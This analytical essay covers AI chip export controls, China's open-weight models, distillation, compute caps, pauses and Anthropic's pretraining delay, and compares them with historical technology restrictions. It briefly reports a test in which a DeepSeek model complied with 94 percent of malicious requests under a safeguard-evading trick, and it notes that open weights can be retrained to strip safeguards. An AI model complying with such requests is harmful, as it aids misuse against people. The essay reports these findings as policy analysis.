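The controls therefore seem to have changed which efficiency problems Chinese engineers worked on, but there is much less evidence that they raised the overall rate of progress. This fits what Newell, Jaffe and Stavins found for household appliances. A firmer answer would require comparing Chinese and American research over time, which one recent study attempts.

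### The study of China's open models

Most leading American companies keep their best models on their own computers. Chinese companies have more often released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) ask whether the American restrictions encouraged these releases. They reason that a developer who might lose access to foreign chips or services has more use for a model that nobody can take away.

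Their main test uses GitHub, a website where programmers share code in collections called repositories. A programmer who wants to build on a repository makes a copy, known as a fork. The study counts forks in the five weeks before and after four American decisions: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It compares Chinese with American activity, and repositories about language models with all others:

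effect = (China, language models − US, language models) − (China, other − US, other)

Compared with the week before the decision, weekly forks per language-model repository rose by 0.143 in the Chinese group and 0.012 in the American one. That is one extra Chinese fork a week for every seven repositories and one extra American fork for every 83. The difference was largest around the rules that directly limited access to chips.

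The study has no direct record of where programmers were, so it assigns a fork to China if it happened in the first 18 hours of the day and to the United States if it happened in the last six. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time. If the study does too, its Chinese group includes the whole working day in Europe and the morning in New York. A worldwide rise in interest would then raise the Chinese count about three times as much as the American one, because the Chinese group covers three times as many hours. The actual ratio is about 12 to 1, so the difference in hours can't be the whole explanation, but it could inflate the result a good deal.

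Other events around the same dates could also have affected the number of forks. The week before the October 2022 rule was a national holiday in China, so forks would have risen afterwards even without the rule. Comparing language models with other repositories should remove most of that effect, but it can't remove the effect of news about language models, such as DeepSeek's release of V3 three and a half weeks after the December 2024 rule.

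Jin and colleagues also count papers on six topics related to saving computing power, such as compressing models and running them on phones. They report that China's relative emphasis on these topics grew after October 2022. But they measure emphasis by subtracting the number of American papers on these topics from the number of Chinese ones, and China was publishing more AI papers of every kind. If each country published 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency, and Chinese output then doubled with the same share on efficiency, the difference would rise from 0 to 100 without any change in emphasis. Comparing efficiency papers as a share of each country's AI papers would be a better test. The data also begin in 2022, leaving only three quarters before the controls to check for an existing trend.

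Jin and colleagues claim only that the restrictions were "associated with" these changes. China's government had already backed open-source software in its 2021 five-year plan. A company that is behind also has a commercial reason to release its model openly, since giving it away can win users. Meta did this with its Llama models, though no export rule limited its supply of chips. The controls may well have strengthened the Chinese preference for open models, but they probably didn't create it.

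### Distillation

A Chinese laboratory can also benefit from American chips without buying, smuggling or renting any. It can collect answers from a stronger American model and train its own model to imitate them, a method called distillation. The American company's computers have already done the heavy computation needed to produce good answers. Distillation is therefore a way around the controls if their aim is to keep American computing power out of Chinese models.

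Companies commonly distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic restrict in their terms of use. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that the practice had spread from universities to mainstream industry. In 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. They also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

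The US government made its accusations formal in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of how they develop AI. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

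Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, its first reasoning model. But R1 came out in January 2025, and the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. Those two models could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models. These inconsistencies are a reason to treat the advisory's account of particular models with caution, though they don't refute the general charge.

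China's Commerce Ministry replied that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). The Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). At private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice and made no firm commitment, but said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, a US official told Reuters.

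Any part of China's progress that came from distillation does not support the efficiency claim, because it was not a product of ingenuity under scarcity. An American official told Reuters that US officials consider industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a way to measure how much each factor contributed.

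Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3, so distillation can't replace the main stage of training, which uses most of the computing power. It can matter much more in the final stage, when developers use a small number of very good examples to teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. A laboratory that depends on distillation for those skills will find it hard to overtake the models it is copying. AsiaOne also notes that distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

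### Safety and open weights

The controls were meant to limit how much AI China has, not to make that AI less prone to accidents or misuse. A more efficient Chinese model is therefore a setback for the controls, because it gets more ability out of each chip.

By a broader standard, most of the displaced effort neither helped nor harmed safety. A better chip or a cheaper training method helps developers whether or not they build their models carefully. None of the six research topics that Jin and colleagues tracked concerns safety, so their study can't show whether Chinese safety research grew or shrank. Some Chinese laboratories do such research, including Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped write a framework in 2025 for managing the risks of advanced models. But there is no sign that a shortage of chips led to this work.

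The shortage of chips may even have led companies to give less attention to safeguards, since testing a model takes staff and computing time. In September 2025 a US government testing centre reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The test can't show whether the shortage caused the difference. It is also more than a year old, and the centre is part of the department that runs the export controls.

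Open weights are the part of China's response that matters most for safety. They let outside researchers examine a model more closely than they usually can when it stays on a company's servers. They also let anyone retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model once its weights are public. Other people also keep modifying open models after release. Jin and colleagues compared 189 official American and Chinese open-weight models with 1,792 versions that others had made from them. The best of these versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, most clearly among small models, which need the least hardware.

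Chip limits constrain training, when a developer needs thousands of chips in one place. Once a company has published a model, people with far fewer chips can use and improve it. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some model weights, but it exempted any that a developer had already published, and BIS has now repealed the weight controls as well. Published models also move between the United States and China in both directions. American programmers and researchers widely use Chinese open-weight models, and Chan reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has been gaining users in the United States.

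## What AI research would do under a limit on training

Export controls limit which countries can buy AI chips. Governments could also limit how anyone uses the chips. Most proposals for this concern training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Such a limit could take four forms.

| Limit | What it restricts | What researchers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold that triggers duties | Nothing directly, but developers above it must meet safety or reporting rules | Train models of any size |
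| Cap on training compute | Operations used for training | Train smaller models, run models for longer, find better algorithms |
| Cap on hardware | The combined speed of a developer's chips | Use the permitted chips for longer, find better algorithms |
| Pause | Development of more capable models for a set time | Make chips and, depending on the wording, improve algorithms and existing models |

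### The thresholds in force

Hard caps on training are still only proposals. The European Union and California regulate developers who train large models, but neither forbids a training run because of its size. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers above it must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $500 million a year must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A 2023 federal order in the United States also required reports, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

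A fixed threshold goes out of date in two ways. Training compute for the largest models has been doubling about every six months, so more models cross the threshold each year. Better methods also let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute, so a capable model may stay below it. DeepSeek's V3, for example, was trained with about a third of the compute set as the EU threshold. The European Commission can still classify such a model as a systemic risk, but it must notice the model first. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU threshold to 10²⁶, which would ease the first problem but make the second worse.

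### What a cap leaves open

Under a hard cap on training compute, a developer who couldn't train a larger model could still get better results from a smaller one, for example by using more computation when the model runs. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before they answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this was worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute for pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Each answer takes more computation, but a cap on training wouldn't count it.

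Developers could also keep training an existing model. Whether this gets around a cap depends on how the government counts the added compute. California adds a developer's later training to the original total. In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A hard cap with a similar rule would let a company add nearly 10²⁵ operations to a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵.

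A cap on hardware would restrict running models as well as training them, so it would burden customers more than a limit on training alone. It would also limit only how fast a developer can compute. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, working at 40 percent of their top speed, perform about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, training GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would take about a week. GPT-3 would take about three years and DeepSeek V3 more than 30, so developers could practically get around the cap by waiting only if their models were small.

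Governments would also have trouble counting operations. Ansari finds that the existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. Software can recognise AI training in a data centre with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a customer trying to hide the training. Meters built into chips would be harder to evade. By one estimate, they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips had them.

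### How long a cap would hold

Suppose a capability needs 100 times as much training compute as the cap allows. If algorithmic efficiency, the capability a method yields from a given amount of compute, improves by a factor of g each year, the capability comes within the cap after

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(g)

| Assumption | Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years until the capability fits under the cap |
|---|---|---|
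| The cap slows research | 2 | 6.6 |
| Research continues as before | 3 | 4.2 |
| Redirected effort speeds research up | 5 | 2.9 |

The middle row uses a common estimate of past progress, but published figures vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts progress at a factor of 3 to 60 a year, and at 60 the cap would hold for little more than a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2 on one standard measure fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

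The cap delays the capability even in the last row. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010. If the largest models today are exactly at the cap, then without it a developer could increase compute fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, a combined gain of 12 times, and would reach the capability in 1.9 years. The cap therefore delays the capability by 2.3 years if research continues as before, and by one year if redirected effort raises the efficiency gain to fivefold a year. Efficiency would have to improve twelvefold a year to eliminate the delay.

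One more gain as large as the one from reasoning models would cover half the distance on a logarithmic scale, cutting the wait from 4.2 years to 2.1. Chip meters might also come too late. Ansari cites an estimate that they would be widespread in five and a half to eight years, and in two of the three rows the capability arrives before then.

A government could respond by lowering the cap. If efficiency triples every year, it would have to cut the cap to a third of its level each year to keep the capability out of reach. After ten years, a cap that began at 10²⁵ operations would have fallen to about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2. *The Closing Window* points out that the computers involved would eventually be too small and numerous to monitor, and that limits on compute would become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to reach the capability.

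### What it takes to find a better algorithm

The row of the table closest to the truth depends partly on how much computing power researchers need to invent better methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, was the first to measure this. He catalogued 36 innovations that developers had used to pretrain two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he added up the operations in all the experiments in the original research paper and recorded the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

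Many of the innovations took little computation to develop. The Google researchers who introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips, roughly a fiftieth of the computation used to train GPT-2. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's memory among chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

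Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have fitted under various caps. About half would have remained possible if each project had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, and about half if each had been limited to the speed of eight H100s. Both caps are far stricter than one that would stop only the largest training runs. Researchers could also have adapted by using less computation, running their chips for longer or stopping unpromising experiments sooner. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries. The result is inconvenient for Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. He proposes combining caps with other legal limits.

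The catalogue leaves out some large uses of computation. Papers seldom report all the failed attempts before a success, and showing that an idea works in a very large model can take much more computation than the first experiments did. The catalogue also omits innovations that companies kept secret and everything after pretraining, where developers now do much of their work.

Among innovations that used a significant amount of computation, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues to 2028, the median will be 10²⁴ operations and the median hardware about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although developers used 10 to 100 times those amounts for the largest models of 2025.

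### Gains that depend on scale

Barnett counts every innovation equally, but a few account for most of the improvement. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with one modern component removed at a time and measured how much extra computation each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components saved less than a factor of two. Combined, the improvements they tested or found in other studies came to less than 100-fold at small scale.

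Much of the missing gain appeared when they compared designs at different scales. Before the transformer, many language models used a design called LSTM, which processes text one word at a time. To reach an easy accuracy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer. For a harder target it needed 29 times as much. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else they included adds 2.6:

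352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That is still well short of 22,000. Measured in logarithms, 88 percent of it comes from two changes whose benefit depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues infer that algorithmic progress may have looked steady because developers kept spending more on compute, and that a limit on compute could slow that progress substantially.

A cap would then have two effects that Barnett's count does not include. Researchers could still invent a method that works best at large scale, but they would get only part of its benefit. They might also fail to recognise it, because it would look no better than the alternatives in small experiments. They would probably still have recognised the transformer, since its advantage was already about 77-fold at the scale used in 2017.

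If algorithms improved only as fast as they have at small scale, less than 100-fold in 11 years, the capability in the earlier example would stay out of reach for at least 11 years. That estimate is too long for a cap near today's largest models, because a new design could still bring a large gain all at once at that scale. Progress under such a cap seems more likely to be slow for long periods, with an occasional jump, than steady.

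The scale result also relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion, so a small error in the trend would greatly change the factor of 352. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated efficiency gains from models' test scores but had too little data to check whether those gains depend on scale.

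The two studies make the doubling row more plausible than the fivefold row, though neither study rules out the fivefold row. The shortage of chips in China seems to have changed which efficiency problems engineers worked on more than it raised the rate of progress. Still, the theory of induced innovation predicts that a cap would draw researchers toward efficiency, and Barnett himself allows that "scarcity breeds creativity" and that researchers under a cap might favour methods suited to small models.

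### Limiting experiments as well as training runs

A cap on individual training runs could even speed up the search for better algorithms, because a company that may not use its chips for a very large run can use them for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

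Doubling the compute for experiments multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.45, an increase of about 37 percent. Efficiency would then grow 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold, and the capability in the example would arrive after 3.1 years instead of 4.2. A company that already uses most of its research compute for experiments has less to redirect, so it would gain less.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the experiments too. Each company would disclose how it divides its computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and no more than 15 percent could go to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64 percent. By Tadepalli's formula, dropping to 15 percent would cut the rate of progress by about half if the number and productivity of researchers stayed the same. The company could use the freed chips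 to serve customers or do safety research.

The limit would weaken as companies bought more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, and so quadruples in a year. Fifteen percent of that would be nearly as much as the company was using before the limit. The company would still be far behind where it would have been without the limit, and Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of about a year before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. They admit that the line between capability research and other research is hard to draw and that they aren't confident in the details.

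AI systems now do part of this research themselves, so a cap on training compute could fail altogether. Better algorithms would produce better AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms, all on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated when such a loop would speed up without more people or computing power. It would do so if each one-point rise in a model's score on an index of AI capabilities made research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9 percent, and think that is probably too high because it relies on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. That figure has been rising, however, so a cap that would work with today's models might not work with later ones.

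### The overhang argument against a pause

A pause avoids many of the problems of a cap because it can also cover smaller models and algorithmic research. The main technical objection is that progress could be faster and more dangerous afterwards. Suppose governments stop all work on AI capabilities for five years while chip makers keep working. When the pause ends, developers can immediately train with much more computing power than before. This unused potential is called an overhang, and it may lead to several years of progress in a few months. Researchers would then have little time to study each generation of models before the next one.

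The size of the overhang depends on how much chips improve and how many are built while the limit lasts. Barnett cites an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. At that rate, a developer with the same budget could train with about 3.7 times as much compute after five years. If total computing power instead kept doubling every six months, it would grow about a thousandfold over the same period. But AI companies are among the main customers for these chips, and they would have little reason to keep buying so many if they couldn't train new models.

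Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, which came from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. He described the search in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a post for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. He was looking for cases where an outside event interrupted a steady trend, and rapid growth back toward the trend followed because an important input had improved during the interruption.

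The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, while engineers kept developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite returning to the old trend. Progress in optical cables also paused and then fully recovered, but the pause was technical, because the next generation of cable needed three improvements at once. For alcohol after Prohibition, Heninger found no usable data on costs, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheaper. He concludes that overhang is uncommon and shouldn't be the default expectation for AI.

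He suggests several reasons. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, because the people who won it are still there when it is due to end. Investors and students move to other fields, and some don't come back. And a ban reduces demand for the input, so the input improves more slowly too.

Heninger's search is less conclusive than its size suggests. Most technologies never go through an externally imposed pause that later ends completely, so most of the several hundred graphs could not have shown an overhang. Many contained pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but Heninger doesn't say how many of those had an outside cause. Among the cases he describes in detail, only the land speed record and Prohibition meet the conditions. One showed partial catch-up, and the other lacked the necessary data.

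The recombinant DNA moratorium may be another partial example. Heninger cites it as a ban that gave way to strict rules. But methods for sequencing and synthesising DNA improved during the moratorium, and bacteria were making human insulin about three and a half years after the Asilomar meeting. The field was too new in 1974 to have a trend, so nobody can say whether it was catching up. A more dramatic example is the enormous fleet the United States built after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s lapsed, but the country was then fighting a world war and would have built one anyway.

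AI also depends more directly on its input than most of these technologies do. A developer can often improve a model by training a larger version on more chips, whereas a car would have to be redesigned to use a jet engine. Overhang therefore seems a serious risk if a pause is short, has a known end date and does not restrict chip production. A long pause with an uncertain end would give companies less reason to prepare for the restart.

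### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic is now trying a short, partial pause. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company intended to use the delay to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend, and the security that protects its parameters from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to alignment and related projects.

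In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead, but he argues that companies need to slow down. He considers six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI development, expect the six-week delay to have almost no effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median effect of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the delay, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the figure. Researchers can keep improving algorithms and data during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November.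 This would be a small overhang, but it is still a forecast because the run hasn't begun.

Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because six weeks may matter a great deal to Anthropic's competitive position and very little to when the technology becomes dangerous. The estimate covers only the pause in pretraining, so the transfer of staff could add to the effect. It is also unclear how much Anthropic is giving up. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use its chips for their later training, as it might have done anyway. Outsiders can't check this without the kind of audited disclosure that Larsen and Dean propose.

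The same group expects more from restrictions on AI-assisted research. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

| Measure | Estimated median delay | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks without pretraining | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, repeated for each new model | about 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research |
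| 60- to 90-day wait, repeated for each new model | about 2 months | Full automation of AI research |

A waiting period has more effect than the pretraining delay because it applies again with every model. Research still continues during the wait, with the best model already in use. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the reason even a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by only about four months. They used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so their result doesn't independently support the project's estimates.

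## What separates substitution from evasion across the cases

Of the five restrictions, only the one on CFCs clearly led firms to develop safer substitutes for most uses. The rest led mainly to compliance or to evasion through workarounds and relocation.

| Case | What governments restricted | Who had to comply | Demand that remained | Main response | Evidence that the restriction caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
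| CFCs | Production and consumption | Eventually every country | Cooling, foam, cleaning | Safer substitutes | Fairly strong: comparison groups, but the science changed too |
| Stem cells | Federal money for newer lines | American scientists with federal grants | Pluripotent cells | Relocation to other funding and foreign partners | Moderate for lost output, weak for the invention of iPS cells |
| Recombinant DNA | Experiments without enough containment | Laboratories with federal money | Cloned genes, human proteins | Compliance, some safer methods | Weak: interviews and histories |
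| Encryption | Exports of strong products | American exporters | Secret communication | Weakened exports, foreign products | Weak: product counts |
| AI chips | Exports of fast chips and chipmaking tools | American and some allied suppliers | Computing power | Redesigned, smuggled, rented and Chinese chips | Weak: trade data and one study with a rough comparison |

The evidence is best for CFCs and stem cells partly because those two rules surprised people. Patents on CFC substitutes were flat until 1987, and Furman and colleagues called the stem cell policy an interesting experiment because nobody had anticipated its exact form. Governments changed the other three sets of rules in many steps, so there is no clean before and after to compare.

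There is also good evidence that state money replaced some of the missing federal money. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* finds that after voters approved California's $3 billion programme, the state produced 20 percent more stem cell publications than a synthetic control made from other states. The average quality of the papers hardly changed.

### Wide coverage

If a restriction covers everyone, nobody can escape it by moving. The Montreal Protocol came closest to covering everyone, and its trade measures penalised countries that stayed out. Dugoua adds that the Protocol put competing firms on an equal footing. In the stem cell and encryption cases, work continued where the restrictions didn't apply.

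Other evidence doesn't fit the idea that gaps in a rule's coverage lead to evasion. Only a few countries banned CFCs in aerosols in the 1970s, yet companies there switched to pumps and roll-ons because these were cheap. NIH's rules on recombinant DNA didn't bind private companies, but Genentech still chose the synthetic gene. The Montreal Protocol did cover China, but foam makers there used CFC-11 illegally.

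The chip controls cover most of the important suppliers now that Japan and the Netherlands have joined, but the Chinese companies that want the chips never agreed to the controls. Wide coverage makes relocation harder, but it doesn't provide a substitute.

### Rules that name a harm

When a rule describes a product, a company can change the product without removing the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Nvidia did this when it slowed the links between its chips, and software companies did it when they built products to fit the 40-bit limit. For its middle level of biological containment, NIH instead limited an organism's chance of surviving outside the laboratory, and Curtiss engineered a bacterium that met the limit.

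The Montreal Protocol is the main counterexample, because it lists chemicals by name and still had the best result. The list worked because chemists knew that chlorine did the damage, so they could tell in advance which molecules would not harm the ozone layer. Governments could also add to the list, as they did with HCFCs in 1992.

A rule that names a harm also needs someone who can measure that harm. A biologist can count surviving bacteria, but nobody can test a chip for how much it will help a rival's army. Such a rule covers only the harm it names. HFCs satisfied a treaty about ozone while remaining strong greenhouse gases.

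### Separating the harm from what users want

People buy a refrigerator to keep food cold. They don't benefit from the ozone damage that leaking CFCs cause, so a manufacturer can remove that harm and still sell them what they want. Strong encryption is different because people buy it so that nobody else can read their messages, which is what the FBI considers the harm. A manufacturer can't remove that harm without removing the reason to buy the product.

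Substitution is possible when a product can give buyers everything they are paying for without the harm. CFCs meet this condition, though less easily than the refrigerator example suggests, because the stability that made them safe to handle also made them harmful. Chemists had to find molecules that would last for years in a sealed pipe but not in open air. The separation was simpler in some uses, such as asthma inhalers, which need a gas to carry the drug into the lungs but don't need that gas to contain chlorine. The most frequently cited patent in Dugoua's collection is for an aerosol that combines the asthma drug salbutamol with HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine.

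With recombinant DNA, too, the benefit could be separated from the feared harm. Biologists wanted genes and proteins, and the fear was that living organisms might escape. A bacterium that died outside the laboratory could therefore provide the benefit with less risk.

Stem cells are a mixed case. People objected to how scientists obtained the cells, not what the cells could do, so the harm was separable in principle. But nobody knew how to separate it in 2001, so scientists looked for other funding. Even after Yamanaka's discovery, laboratories wanted embryonic lines as a standard for comparison.

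Substitutes for restricted AI chips mostly can't meet the demand without the danger, because Chinese laboratories want computing power and the US government wants to keep it from them. The H20 partly separated two uses of that power, since it was good at running finished models but poor at training them. That distinction is useful only if the government worries much less about China running models than about China training them. A Huawei chip also meets the demand, but it is no safer from Washington's point of view.

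The best evidence for the test comes from within the encryption case. Companies wanted key recovery, the spare-key feature, for stored files, but few wanted it for messages. The government, the period and many of the customers were the same for both uses, but key recovery helped customers with stored files and was little more than a weakness in messages.

The earlier example of a firm choosing between a workaround and a substitute shows why separability matters. The substitute cost 60 to develop and kept all 100 of the firm's sales. Suppose instead that removing the harm also removes part of what buyers want, so that the substitute keeps only a share k of those sales. It then earns 100k − 60, while the workaround still earns 80(1 − p) − 10, where p is the chance that the government extends the rule. The workaround pays better when

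p < (130 − 100k) ÷ 80

| Share of sales the substitute keeps | Profit from the substitute | Firm prefers the substitute when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0.375 |
| 80% | 20 | 0.625 |
| 70% | 10 | 0.75 |
| 50% | −10 | Never |

In the last row, a strong enough threat can make the firm give up the product, but no threat can make it develop the substitute. Encryption makers were probably in roughly this position with key recovery for messages.

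Separability doesn't guarantee substitution. Chinese foam makers used CFC-11 although legal alternatives existed, and chemical companies did little work on new refrigerants before 1987, when no rule required it. Separability seems necessary, but the evidence comes from only two cases, encryption and AI chips. In both, a government restricted exports for security reasons, while other countries remained free to develop the technology. Any of these features could also explain why no safer substitute took over. The difference between files and messages is useful evidence because both shared all of these features.

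### A credible threat of tightening

Chemical companies dropped their research on CFC substitutes around 1981, when regulation looked unlikely, and increased it sharply after 1987. The basic chemistry hadn't changed, so the most likely reason is a change in how likely they thought regulation was. The chip controls are consistent with this, since Nvidia kept selling redesigned chips while the US government was slow to carry out its threats.

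Stem cells are an exception, because American scientists had no substitute to move to when they feared losing all federal funding in early 2001. A threat of tighter rules did not prompt the synthetic insulin gene either, since Genentech's founders could ignore the rules in their own laboratory.

A threat's credibility is also hard to judge except by its results. If historians call a threat credible because firms acted on it, its credibility can't explain why they acted. The Montreal Protocol is the best test because governments wrote down the timetable and trade measures before firms responded.

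### A substitute that buyers accept

A substitute could spread quickly when it suited buyers and their equipment. The US Food and Drug Administration approved HCFC-22 for fast-food foam packaging in 1988, a year after the Montreal Protocol. The Clipper chip and chi-1776 did not suit their users, and neither lasted.

Subsidies don't seem to have been necessary for developing CFC substitutes. Dugoua knows of no grants or subsidies specifically for that research, so firms apparently paid for it because they expected to sell the results.

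None of the five cases clearly contradicts this explanation, but the explanation nearly restates the outcome, since a substitute that buyers reject can't replace anything. It also overlaps with separability. Buyers rejected key recovery for messages because it took away part of what they were paying for. Chi-1776 is more informative because it separated the harm from the benefit and was still too awkward to keep.

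### Technologies that people gave up

In the five cases, few people simply stopped. Stopping looks more common in surveys of technological restraint, meaning decisions not to develop or use a technology. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas lists technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. A longer working list has about 160 candidates, though Maas says many need much more analysis.

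Only some of these cases involve a restriction. Others ended because of cost, infighting or changed priorities. In one case, English inventors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them, so even an imaginary restriction can deter people. Some explanations are doubtful. For example, Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to people seeing petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring, but poor batteries seem a simpler reason.

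AI Impacts has studied three cases in more detail. The first is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) considers a plan to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Until 2006, publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Scientists twice tried to run outdoor experiments after 2010, but opposition stopped both. Governments were unwilling to use the method without such experiments, so stopping the research also kept the method from being used.

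Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, are rare. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* counts at least 60 between 1970 and 2018. It estimates that such trials might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. This is partly because review boards are blamed for approving a trial that goes wrong but get little credit for one that goes well.

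The nuclear power study, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares countries. France got 70 percent of its electricity from nuclear power, while Italy closed all its plants by 1990 after a referendum. In the United States, reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, largely because of stricter safety rules. These countries had much the same technology available, so its physical properties can't explain why they treated it so differently. Similarly, separability may limit the possible responses without determining which one a country chooses.

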